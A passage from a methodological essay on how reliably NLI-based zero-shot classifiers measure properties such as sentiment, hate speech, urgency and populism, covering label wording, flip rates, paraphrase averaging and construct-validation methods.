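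| NLI cross-encoder | 304 million | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Embedding model | 434 million | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Text-generating model | 12.2 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Un-tuned encoders do very badly in Aarab's benchmark, with averages between 0.27 and 0.30. On the four news topics, Aarab's un-tuned BERT reached an accuracy of 26 percent, about the same as guessing, while Ma and colleagues' reached 72 to 78 percent. The two results are compatible because the methods differ. Ma and colleagues used next-sentence prediction, in which the model processes the text and the label together and has an output already trained to judge pairs. Aarab turned the text and the label into separate vectors and measured the angle between them, although nothing in BERT's original training had made such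 vectors comparable. Un-tuned BERT has useful knowledge about which texts belong together that Aarab's method does not detect, so Aarab's comparison cannot show that this knowledge comes from entailment training.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.72 may also partly reflect model size, because the reranker is about 26 times larger. A 0.6-billion-parameter reranker from the same series scored 0.61. Aarab concludes that NLI models plateau as they grow. The large versions beat the smaller ones by an average of 3.5 points, but the largest NLI model in the benchmark has only 406 million parameters, so the results do not show how one with 8 billion would perform.

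No NLI model scored above 0.44 on emotion, but the gap between sentiment and emotion doesn't prove that NLI models fail on abstract properties. The emotion datasets have 6 and 32 classes, while five of the six sentiment datasets have only two, and every other kind of model also did poorly on emotion. The datasets on abusive language offer a fairer comparison because they all have two classes. The best NLI model scored 0.84 on obscenity and 0.82 on general toxicity, but 0.69 on insults, 0.44 on threats and 0.27 on sexism. The 12-billion-parameter text-generating model scored 0.83 on threats and 0.81 on sexism, so the labels in those datasets are learnable. Obscenity depends largely on particular words, while sexism is often implicit, which fits the idea that NLI models do best when a property has its own vocabulary.

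Facebook's model did worst on threats, with an accuracy of 8 percent. Its average recall over the two classes was 52 percent. Both figures can be true only if the model put nearly every comment in the rarer class. Threats are rare on Wikipedia's discussion pages, so the model was almost certainly labeling ordinary comments as threats.

TrueTeacher, another dataset in the benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a summary agrees with a news article. NLI models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, with accuracy close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, even though the task should suit them. The likely reason is that BTZSC gives a model one text and a label sentence, so the article and summary both have to go into the premise, and the hypothesis becomes a statement about how they relate. The usual NLI approach would make the article the premise and the summary the hypothesis. Most of the other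 models also did no better than chance, so the format may have hurt their performance too.

### The case for entailment training

Aarab's results also contain the best evidence in favour of entailment training. Among NLI cross-encoders, those that better separated entailed from non-entailed pairs on five NLI benchmarks were also better at zero-shot classification, and the relationship was almost linear. There would be little reason to expect this if the classifiers worked only by matching topics. This finding is compatible with the instability that Ma and colleagues found, because Aarab compared models that differed widely in NLI skill, while Ma's five models had practically identical NLI accuracy, so their differences in classification must have come from something else. Better NLI results are a reason to prefer one model to another, but they do not guarantee that the better model will do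 well on a particular property.

Aarab also reports that models trained on five varied NLI datasets scored about 6 points higher than two older models with less varied training. Part of this gain probably comes from newer base models. The smaller BERT trained on the varied data averaged 0.49, no higher than one of the older models, while a large DeBERTa reached 0.60.

Laurer and colleagues got better results when they added classification data, which suggests more directly what ordinary NLI training lacks. Their model trained only on NLI did well on two-class sentiment but struggled with tasks less like NLI. They attribute the improvement to practice with hypotheses such as "This app review text expresses positive sentiment", which the added data contained. Models seem able to learn to judge statements about texts, but ordinary NLI data do not teach this well.

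### Which properties the training covers

Entailment training is most likely to help with properties determined by the content of a text, such as whether it reports an injury, whether the people in it need water, or whether a reviewer liked a film. The models can also identify obvious topics, though the results with un-tuned BERT suggest that entailment training contributes little to this. It is less certain to help with emotion and intent, because a reader has to infer them and the labels follow the conventions of a particular dataset.

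A text can entail some statements about harm but not others. "The writer threatens to hurt someone" is a statement about the world, and a threat entails it. But whether instructions would endanger a reader who followed them depends on chemistry or medicine that the text may leave out or get wrong.

Falsifiability has even less to do with NLI data. To judge it, a reader has to work out what a claim rules out and whether anyone could observe what it rules out. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Aarab tested a property of this kind, and their results on sentiment and topics give no reason to assume that a score for "This text is falsifiable" measures falsifiability.

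## How the wording of a label changes the score

Even when entailment training covers a property, the user has to choose one of many sentences that could express it. In *Different hypothesis format/text*, Hugging Face user marcj scored a product review that began "it's quite cheap" against the label "price". The template "This example is {label}." gave a score of 0.976, "This example is about {label}." gave 0.399, and "This text is about {label}." gave 0.293. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first template would detect that the review mentions price, although "This example is price" is not good English. marcj concluded that the first template is the correct one, but one review is not enough evidence for that.

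A score is unreliable if it changes much when the hypothesis is reworded without changing the question. Replacing "This example is racist" with "This text is racist", for instance, should hardly change the score. But "This text is racist" and "This text is hateful" are different claims, so their scores should sometimes differ. Even close paraphrases can differ in meaning. "This text contains racist content" is true of a news report that quotes a slur, but "This text is racist" is not. A fair test of reliability therefore needs hypotheses that a careful reader would accept or reject together for nearly every text in the collection.

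### A test of 111 hypotheses

Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection*, wrote 111 hypotheses by hand and tested each one with three models on four datasets. The models were Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, a multilingual RoBERTa model trained on NLI data, and flan-t5-large, a text-generating model whose training included NLI datasets. The datasets contained Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people, Reddit entries, tweets, and artificial sentences in which the harmless examples deliberately resemble the hateful ones. A text counted as hate speech if its no-neutral score was at least 0.5.

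Small changes in wording made large differences. These are macro F1 scores (in percent) for flan-t5 on the 2,095 Facebook comments:

| Adjective | "This text contains … content" | "This text is …" | "It contains … content" | "It is …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hateful | 71.80 | – | 65.76 | – |
| xenophobic | 66.75 | 55.78 | 52.98 | – |
| racist | 66.49 | 67.91 | 63.12 | 69.14 |

A rule for good templates is hard to derive from these results. "Contains" scores 11 points higher than "is" for "xenophobic" but 1.4 points lower for "racist". Replacing "This text" with "It" lowers the score in three comparisons and raises it in the fourth. Yuzbashyan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the variation, so the typical effect may be smaller. On the comments about migrants, for instance, the same model scored 61.59 with "This text is hostile to migrants" and 61.33 with "This text is hostile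 to immigrants".

Yuzbashyan and colleagues tested whether hypotheses that score well with one model and dataset also score well with others. They listed the F1 scores of all 111 hypotheses for each combination of model and dataset, and correlated the lists. The correlation averages 0.59 when the same model is used on two datasets, but only 0.22 when two models are used on the same dataset. They therefore suggest keeping a successful hypothesis when the data change, but looking for a new one when the model changes.

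The advice to keep the hypothesis suits flan-t5 best, because its correlations between datasets average 0.83. For Facebook's model, the correlations between the Reddit data and the other datasets are only 0.10 to 0.32, so a hypothesis chosen on tweets could do badly on Reddit. The advice about changing models matters to any company that upgrades its filter, because its tests of the old model are poor evidence of how the same hypothesis will work with the new one.

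Label wording also affects how to read benchmarks. Aarab used the same label sentences for every model in BTZSC and did not adjust them to any model or dataset. This prevents anyone from tuning the wording in favour of one model. But if different models respond best to different wordings, their ranking might have been different with another fixed set of sentences.

### When the wrong label wins

Yuzbashyan and colleagues also split the Facebook comments by target and tested hypotheses that named a particular kind of hatred. On the comments about migrants, flan-t5 did best with these five:

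| Hypothesis | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| This text is misandric | 75.11 |
| This text is racist | 66.38 |
| This text is hostile to migrants | 61.59 |
| This text is hostile to immigrants | 61.33 |
| This text is xenophobic | 55.63 |

The hypothesis with "misandric", which means hating men, scored more than 13 points higher than the one naming the actual target. Other models and targets produced similar mismatches. The RoBERTa model's best hypothesis for comments about migrants was "This text is hostile to lgbtq+ community", and flan-t5's best for comments about LGBT people was "This text is racist". Matching hypotheses did better on average, but only Facebook's model did best with a matching hypothesis on both targets.

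One explanation is that flan-t5 responds mainly to general hostility, and that the word "misandric" happens to produce scores for which a threshold of 0.5 separates hateful from harmless comments well. Some of the comments may also attack migrant men in particular. Testing "This text is misandric" on hostile comments about women would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, a high score is weak evidence that a comment expresses hatred of men, even though it detects hate speech fairly well in this collection.

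Choosing the best hypothesis for each test set also makes the method look better than it is. Yuzbashyan and colleagues compared flan-t5's best results, 73.4 percent on the Facebook comments and 78.5 percent on the tweets, with those of trained classifiers. An ensemble trained on the same kind of data as the test set scored higher, at 79.7 and 83.2 percent. An ensemble trained on the other dataset scored lower, at 69.7 and 73.6 percent, so Yuzbashyan and colleagues concluded that the zero-shot method is more versatile. However, finding the best of 111 hypotheses required the test labels, which a zero-shot user would not have and the trained classifiers did not use. Of the nine wordings in the first table, only "This text contains hateful content" beats the second ensemble's 69.7 percent.

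Chance also raises the best score. Suppose all 111 hypotheses had a true F1 of 70 percent, and the limited size of the test set added an independent error to each result, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best result would then be about 74 percent. In practice the errors would be partly correlated, because every hypothesis is tested on the same texts, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still be due to chance. A fairer comparison would choose the hypothesis on separate labelled data, or report the average and worst results along with the best.

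### Labels fitted to a topic

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* compares two sets of labels on its 900 Reddit comments, which respond to false or misleading claims about the ownership of California's water, Donald Trump's remarks on bleach, and a deported man's tattoos. The universal labels were "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The topic-specific sets had six labels each, such as "outrage", "endorse" and "fact-check" for the water claim, which the researchers then mapped back to the three original classes. The table gives macro F1 with universal labels, followed by macro F1 with topic-specific labels:

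| Model | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI (Facebook's entailment model) | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.42 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.41 → 0.54 |

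Random guessing would score about 0.33, so the entailment model was useful only on the water claim, and only with the topic-specific labels. The changes in its scores on the other two claims were not statistically significant. The labels also affected the text-generating models' scores. With the topic-specific labels, four of these models did worse on the bleach claim, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on all three claims. On the water claim, it went from second-worst of the seven zero-shot models to best.

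The paper attributes the improvement on the water claim to the distinctive vocabulary of that debate, which fits the richer labels. The researchers also wrote the topic-specific labels after reading the annotated comments they used for testing, so the labels may fit this sample better than new comments. The new labels also differ in meaning from the old ones. "Outrage" stands for belief in the claim because believers in this debate were often angry at a billionaire couple, but an angry comment that corrected the claim could also get this label, so part of the improvement may come from measuring tone instead of belief. The results show how much the choice of labels matters, but they can't show how much a true paraphrase would change the scores.

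### Measuring the effect of wording

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual decisions change. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) paraphrased the premise, the hypothesis or both in existing entailment examples. Crowd workers checked that the new sentences meant the same, and the researchers removed the few pairs for which the correct answer had still changed, leaving 1,126 pairs. BERT's accuracy was 72.1 percent on the originals and 72.6 percent on the paraphrases, but its answer changed on 9.5 percent of the pairs. About 51 answers went from right to wrong and about 56 from wrong to right, so the changes almost cancelled out. RoBERTa changed 8 percent of its answers, and the much larger GPT-3 changed 10 percent.

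The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when the label is reworded. For a filter, it is often more informative than the change in accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while different users have harmless messages blocked. It also requires no labelled data, since a developer can score a thousand ordinary messages with two synonymous hypotheses and count the disagreements.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, extended the idea to many paraphrases. For each problem, let θ be the share of phrasings that the model answers correctly. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the chance that the model gets two random phrasings of a problem both right or both wrong:

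P = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and let P be the chance that it is right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings of the same problem. If it gets every phrasing right for 80 percent of the problems and every phrasing wrong for the rest, P is 1, and rewording explains none of its errors. If it gets four of five phrasings right for every problem, P is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and all the variation in its correctness comes from rewording. When there are only two possible answers, as in a filter, 1 − P is the flip rate averaged over pairs of phrasings. Srikanth and colleagues found that consistency increased a lot with pretraining (general training on large amounts of text) but not with fine-tuning for the task, so more training on entailment data may do little for reliability.

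A flip rate doesn't show why decisions changed. In this invented example, a developer scores five comments with three wordings of the same label:

| Comment | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A and B disagree on two of the five comments. They rank the comments in the same order, so lowering B's threshold to 0.25 would remove the disagreement. C gives the same five scores as A, but to different comments. A and C flag the same number of comments but disagree on four of the five, and no choice of threshold can remove that disagreement.

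It therefore helps to compare the distributions of scores as well. One measure of divergence is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of texts flagged under two wordings. This is 0.4 for A and B and 0 for A and C. If the divergence is large, a threshold chosen for one wording may not suit the other. A small divergence is reassuring only if the flip rate is also low, as the comparison of A and C shows.

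A developer with labelled data should also fix the list of wordings in advance and report the range of accuracy or F1 across all of them. In Yuzbashyan and colleagues' results, the range for "xenophobic" is 13.8 points over three wordings. A range grows as people try more wordings, so it means little without the number of wordings tried.

### Averaging over paraphrases

The simplest remedy is to score each text with several synonymous hypotheses and combine the results. If the errors from different wordings are independent, averaging five wordings reduces the typical error by 55 percent. But paraphrases usually share words, so they probably share errors. If every hypothesis contains the word "harmful", for example, averaging cannot remove an error caused by that word. If the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces the typical error by only 23 percent,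 and no number of paraphrases can reduce it by more than 29 percent.

The three scores that marcj reported have a mean of 0.56 and a median of 0.40, so the decision at a threshold of 0.5 also depends on how the developer combines them. Averaging multiplies the computation by the number of paraphrases, and it works only for sentences that mean the same thing. Combining hypotheses about different parts of a definition, as some hate speech detectors do, changes what the score measures.

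### Describing the label

Another remedy is to explain the label more fully, because short labels can fail badly when texts never use their words. *EpiLens* (2026) includes an NLI baseline that sorts 214 epidemiology papers by the type of data they use. One label, "Traditional", covered standard sources such as case counts and hospital admissions. Most of the papers belonged in this class, but the model almost never chose it, probably because authors who report case counts rarely call them traditional. The average overlap between the model's labels and the correct ones was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.843.

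Replacing the label names with one-sentence definitions lowered the NLI model's scores on most of the tasks in *EpiLens*. This may be because a longer hypothesis contains more claims, and a text must support all of them to entail the hypothesis. Burnham and colleagues recommend short hypotheses that reduce the task to a simple yes-or-no question.

Descriptions seem to work better as training data. In *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) trained models on related terms, dictionary definitions and short phrases for each label, without any of the texts to be classified. They used versions of RoBERTa that fill in a missing word, as in "Question: What is the topic of this article? Answer: ___", rather than entailment models. Over nine topic and sentiment datasets and 14 such patterns, the smaller model's average accuracy rose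 from 54.7 to 72.2 percent, and the larger model's from 58.8 to 77.7 percent.

The choice of pattern also mattered less. On film reviews, the standard deviation of the larger model's accuracy across patterns fell from 17 points to between 1.1 and 1.4. On news topics, it fell only from 7.8 points to between 4.6 and 6.4. But Gao and colleagues trained a separate model for each pattern, so the results show only that the choice of pattern before training matters less. A trained model might still lose accuracy if somebody reworded its pattern later.

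For texts in other languages, translating the hypothesis may worsen the results. Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) used NLI models to classify emotions and found that English hypotheses worked consistently better, even when the texts were not in English.

### Training on paraphrases

Burnham and colleagues tried to train their Political DEBATE models to be less sensitive to wording. Their training collection, PolNLI, has 201,691 political documents and 852 hypotheses. GPT-4o wrote three synonymous versions of each hypothesis, and the researchers deleted those that differed too much in meaning from the original. They then assigned each document one version at random and swapped some common words, such as "text" and "document". This produced 2,834 different phrasings. Training on several forms of the same label should make a model less likely to rely on the details of any one of them.

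They also considered wording when choosing which checkpoint to release. They reworded hypotheses and made small edits to documents to see whether the answers changed, and later compared checkpoints on "hypothesis stability" as well as accuracy. This is good practice because two checkpoints with the same accuracy can have very different flip rates. To test the models on unfamiliar labels, they kept some hypotheses and all their paraphrases out of the training data.

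The finished models beat general-purpose NLI models on the PolNLI test set, but they had also been trained on a lot of political data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the paraphrases contributed. The test set also excludes documents whose human and GPT-4 labels differed, many of which were probably borderline. When Burnham and colleagues checked 400 of GPT-4o's labels by hand, they disagreed with 30, and judged that 16 of those 30 documents could reasonably be read either way. Wording is likely to matter most for such documents. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa changed 5.5 percent of the answers it had originally got right, but 20.9 percent of those it had got wrong. A flip rate measured on PolNLI may therefore be too low for a filter that handles contested messages.

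### Is sensitivity to wording an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive language models are to wording. They gave seven text-generating models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. One model, Gemma-2, scored between 25 and 90 percent across the templates on a set of multiple-choice science questions under a common automatic scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

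For chatbots, this is a strong argument. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise, and changing the prompt can change the form of the answer without changing its content. A judge that recognises paraphrases removes this error. Hua and colleagues also had people grade some of the answers, and the human grades closely matched the judge's.

The argument doesn't excuse entailment models, because their output is the score itself, not a written answer that software could misread. If rewording the hypothesis moves the score from 0.98 to 0.29, a filter will act differently. The unstable scoring method for multiple-choice questions in *Flaw or Artifact?* also chose the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than matching written answers. This is closer to reading an entailment score than to reading a chatbot's reply,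 and it suggests that a model able to answer a question correctly can still give unstable numbers. The analogy is imperfect because entailment training teaches a model to produce the scores that people later read, while a chatbot's training does not focus on the probabilities of answer options.

Stable accuracy can also hide flips in chatbots. The human graders looked at 50 questions from each benchmark, and the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on only 73 percent of them. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52 percent. These numbers are not comparable with the flip rates of 8 to 10 percent for a single paraphrase, because 12 templates give a model more chances to change its answer. Hua and colleagues were mainly asking whether benchmarks rank models consistently, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out for that purpose,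 but not for a filter that decides about one message at a time.

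## Testing whether a score tracks the property it is named after

Suppose a housing association receives thousands of messages from tenants and wants to answer the urgent ones first. It scores each message against the hypothesis "This message is urgent", and several paraphrases of the hypothesis give almost the same ranking. The top messages may still be the angriest ones, because people often write angrily about urgent problems. A tenant who calmly reports a smell of gas would then wait longer for an answer than one who angrily asks for a parking permit.

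In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "measurement by renaming" for the mistake of giving a convenient number the name of a social concept without checking that the two correspond. They discuss distances between text embeddings, which researchers have used to measure novelty, creativity and bias. Part of their argument is a proof that, under common assumptions, a model trained only to reproduce the distribution of texts cannot single out one underlying factor, because a rotated mixture of the factors would produce exactly the same texts. The proof does not apply to entailment models, which learn from labelled pairs. But those labels concern entailment, so nothing in the training forces the score for "This message is urgent" to separate urgency from anger.

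### Covering the whole definition

The association first needs to define urgency. For example, a message could count as urgent if someone could be hurt, or damage could spread, unless somebody acts within a day. This covers gas leaks and burst pipes, but also a broken front-door lock and a frail tenant without heating. Li and colleagues recommend listing the parts of the definition and the likely confounders, then collecting texts that experts consider clearly high, clearly low or borderline. If the model gives high scores to burst pipes but not to broken locks, it measures only part of urgency, even if most urgent messages are about pipes and its accuracy is therefore high.

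*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) suggests testing each component of a construct separately. Its example is "care" in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types. A text expresses care if it presents a being as suffering, its author treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance towards it, and the concern is distinct from neighbouring ones such as fairness or loyalty. Pita's method requires a supporting passage for each component and combines the results by a stated rule. An entailment model cannot quote passages, but it can score each component as a separate hypothesis, which makes errors easier to diagnose. An accident report, for instance, should pass the test for suffering but fail the one for the author's moral stance. The component scores can still rest on shortcuts, so they need validating too.

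### From one label to a scale

Political scientists already build scales from many hypotheses. APSI's *Description and Methodology of the Automated Political Stance Identification* explains a tool that uses Burnham and colleagues' Political DEBATE model to score political texts on populism, economic ideology and support for liberal democracy. The tool's developers derived the hypotheses from political theory and the codebooks of expert surveys. The populism scale has 11 populist hypotheses (for example, that corrupt elites have betrayed ordinary people) and 11 pluralist ones (for example, that courts should protect minority rights).

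The tool first checks whether the text is relevant. If no hypothesis about democratic governance reaches 0.6, it returns no score, which avoids rating the populism of a lunch menu. Otherwise it averages the entailment scores on each side and computes

score = 5 + 5 × (populist average − pluralist average)

A scale like this covers more of the definition than the single hypothesis "This text is populist", and the errors of individual hypotheses partly cancel out. Users can also see which hypotheses produced a high score. Taking the difference between two opposed sides also helps when a model tends to give high scores to every hypothesis about a long text, because both averages rise and the difference stays roughly the same.

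The formula also makes the score depend on both how many populist ideas a text contains and how strongly it expresses them. Suppose a speech gets 0.95 on two populist hypotheses and 0.02 on the other 20. With equal weights, the populist average is 0.19 and the final score is 5.8, which APSI labels "Moderate". "Strong populist" begins at 8, which requires the averages to differ by 0.6, so the speech would have to support most of the populist hypotheses. A short post can therefore hardly score as strongly populist, however extreme it is. The current list gives the hypotheses different weights, which changes the exact numbers but doesn't fix the problem.

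Some scales also overlap. Hypotheses about press freedom and independent courts appear on both the pluralist side of the populism scale and the supportive side of the democracy scale. A text that defends the courts moves both scores, so the scores would correlate somewhat even if populism and opposition to democracy were unrelated.

APSI also reports a confidence value, 1 / (1 + 4 × variance), which it lowers if both sides receive strong support. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so without that penalty the confidence can never fall below 0.5. The value measures how closely the model's outputs agree, and they could agree and all be wrong. To check the scores themselves, the developers asked researchers who had published on these subjects to rate 20 texts per dimension, and received 71 responses on populism, 37 on economic ideology and 38 on liberal democracy. With only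 20 texts, a correlation of 0.80 between the scores and the expert ratings would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.92.

### Agreement with other measures and separation from neighbours

The housing association could ask experienced repair coordinators to rate 500 messages for urgency, then correlate their ratings with the model's scores. A low correlation would be a warning but would not show which measure was at fault. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes only that uncorrelated measures may not be measuring the same construct.

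A high correlation can also mislead, because people and models can make the same mistake. Pita describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged romantic attraction. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negations as signs of rejection, although in these conversations negations weakly predicted attraction. Exchanging details is an imperfect measure of attraction, since it depends on two people, but the raters' agreement was clearly poor evidence that they could predict how the dates would end.

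In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to examine agreement and separation together. Researchers measure at least two properties with at least two methods and correlate every pair of results. In the table below, entailment models A and B both score the tenants' messages for urgency and anger. The numbers are invented.

| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Correlations that support validity | Correlations that show the models' habits |
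|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (A) and urgency (B) | Property | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Anger (A) and anger (B) | Property | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Urgency (A) and anger (A) | Model | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Urgency (B) and anger (B) | Model | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Urgency (A) and anger (B) | Neither | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Anger (A) and urgency (B) | Neither | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The evidence supports a score's name if scores for the same property agree across models and scores for different properties correlate weakly, even within one model. It counts against the name if scores depend more on the model than on the named property. For example, one model might give high scores to long messages whatever the hypothesis. Yuzbashyan and colleagues' hate speech results suggest such differences between models, since the same hypotheses did well more consistently across datasets than across models, but they compared accuracy figures rather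 than scores for individual texts. A complete matrix also includes the reliability of each score, because an unstable score cannot correlate strongly with anything.

If all six correlations were about 0.8, the two models would agree closely on urgency, but neither would separate it from anger. Some correlation between the properties is legitimate, since an urgent problem such as a flooded kitchen can also make people angry. The coordinators' ratings provide a benchmark for how much to expect. If their ratings of urgency and anger correlate at 0.3 and a model's scores correlate at 0.8, its scores probably conflate the two properties. Human ratings are also a better second method than another entailment model, because two models trained on the same data may share the same biases.

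### A validation with real messages

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these checks to more than 200,000 short messages that residents of low-security correctional facilities wrote to one another as part of their therapy. Each message was either an "affirmation" of good behaviour or a "correction" of bad behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether residents influence one another's conduct, and used Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* to score the messages against four competing labels: community support, personal growth, rule violations and disruptive conduct.

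The researchers first split the messages into two parts. An AI model proposed labels from one part, and the researchers chose the final four and scored only the other part. This prevented them from fitting the labels to the messages they later analysed. They then showed 80 messages from the first part to paid survey participants. More than 91 percent agreed that each label captured a meaningful aspect of the messages, and 89.7 percent agreed that the four labels together did. This is mild evidence that the labels cover what matters in the messages, since people tend to agree with such questions and four sensible labels may still leave out something important.

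Nath and colleagues next ran a placebo check, replacing the four labels with arbitrary ones for 1,000 messages. The median scores were about 0.25, as an even split would give, and did not differ between affirmations and corrections. With the real labels, the positive labels scored much higher for affirmations and the negative labels scored much higher for corrections. This shows that the separation depended on the choice of labels. A harder test would have used placebos with the same tone but different meanings, such as "good news" and "bad weather". If those had separated the messages equally well, the model would probably have been responding to tone.

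Staff had already tagged every message as an affirmation or a correction, and a classifier that used only the four scores predicted these tags almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random affirmation above a random correction, was 0.977 in the women's unit and 0.982 in the men's. Nath and colleagues sensibly conclude only that the scores distinguish positive from negative emotions.

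Two further surveys compared the scores with human judgment. In each, 100 participants sorted 50 messages apiece into the four labels, so that 1,000 messages received five ratings each. The correlations between the model's scores and the human ratings were:

| Label | Messages grouped by recipient | Messages grouped by sender |
|---|---|---|
| Community support | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Personal growth | 0.75 | 0.74 |
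| Rule violations | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disruptive conduct | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The model and the participants agreed on the most likely label 70.5 percent of the time in one survey and 71.5 percent in the other. A model that recognised only tone, and guessed between the two labels with that tone, would agree about 50 percent of the time. The model therefore seems to distinguish between labels with the same tone, although it would also beat 50 percent by favouring the more common label in each pair.

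These correlations compare the model's score for each label with human ratings of the same label. To test whether the labels are distinct, one would also correlate the model's score for rule violations with the human ratings of disruptive conduct. If that correlation were also close to 0.80, there would be little reason to treat the two as different measures. The data for this test already exist and cost about $750 per survey, whereas Nath and colleagues estimate that having people label all the messages would have cost about $300,000. They also used the human ratings to correct the model's remaining biases. After the correction, fewer of the apparent influences between residents were statistically significant, largely because the ratings covered only 6 to 10 percent of residents.

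### Questionnaires for language models

Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, used entailment scores to measure language models rather than texts. They treated 88 models as participants and gave them questionnaires on anxiety, depression and "sense of coherence", the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful. Most of the models were small encoders that cannot hold a conversation, so the researchers rewrote the questions as 1,408 pairs of premises and hypotheses. For example, they paired the premise "People whom I counted on failed me" with the hypothesis "It often happened to me". The premise doesn't specify how often this happened, so a preference for "often" over "rarely" should reveal a pessimistic bias.

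A raw score can reflect the model's bias towards a word rather than the property being measured. In an example from Reuben and colleagues, "often" scored 0.95 after "failed me", which looks pessimistic, but 0.99 after "helped me". "Always" was more informative, scoring 0.63 after "failed" and 0.003 after "helped". The researchers therefore normalised the scores across both the frequency words and the verbs before adding them up.

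The results broadly matched findings from human psychology. Across the 88 models, anxiety and depression correlated at 0.765, and sense of coherence correlated with them at −0.752 and −0.849, respectively. But these figures resemble the case in which every correlation in the matrix is high. Random error weakens observed correlations, and the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Reuben and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.71 for anxiety and 0.92 for depression, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely a scale's questions agree. The corrected correlation is 0.765 / √(0.71 × 0.92), or about 0.95. This correction is rough and may overshoot, but it suggests that the two scales rank the models almost identically. A general tendency towards negative statements could explain this just as well as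 two related traits could.

Reuben and colleagues considered this possibility. The sentiment of the prompts correlated with their entailment scores at 0.713 for anxiety and 0.406 for depression, and they argue that the difference points to distinct constructs. It could also come from differences in how the two questionnaires are worded. Their better test was an experiment in which they trained seven models further on different kinds of text and measured them again. The average scores changed as follows:

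| Further training on | Anxiety | Depression | Sense of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive sentences | +0.31 | +0.67 | −0.81 |
| Sentences expressing coherence | −0.33 | −0.26 | +0.25 |
| Hate speech with negative sentiment | +0.06 | +0.37 | −0.65 |

All the changes in the first two rows were statistically significant, but none of the changes after hate speech were. Reuben and colleagues count this as discriminant evidence, because hate speech should also have changed the scores if the scales measured only negativity. The anxiety result supports this well, since the score barely moved. But the depression score rose more than half as much as it did after depressive text, and sense of coherence fell 80 percent as much. With only seven models, changes of that size can easily fail to reach significance, so the experiment does not rule out a general response to negative text.

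### Contrast pairs

The housing association could test its urgency score with pairs of messages such as "Water is coming through the ceiling" and "Water came through the ceiling last year", which share most of their words but differ in urgency. It could also write polite and furious versions of the same report. A valid urgency score should change a lot within the first kind of pair and little within the second. If making a message urgent raises the score by an average of 0.15 and making it angry raises it by 0.40, the score reflects anger more than urgency. McCoy and colleagues exposed the word-overlap shortcut in a similar way, using sentences that kept the words but changed the meaning.

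Li and colleagues propose using such pairs in the score itself. A language model rewrites each text to remove the property while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. If a report of a gas leak scores 0.80 and a neutral message about gas appliances scores 0.65, only 0.15 remains as evidence of urgency. They developed this "counterfactual neutralization" for embeddings, but the subtraction works for any score. However, the rewrite must remove only the property being measured. If the language model also removes the tenant's anger, the difference will include the effect of anger.

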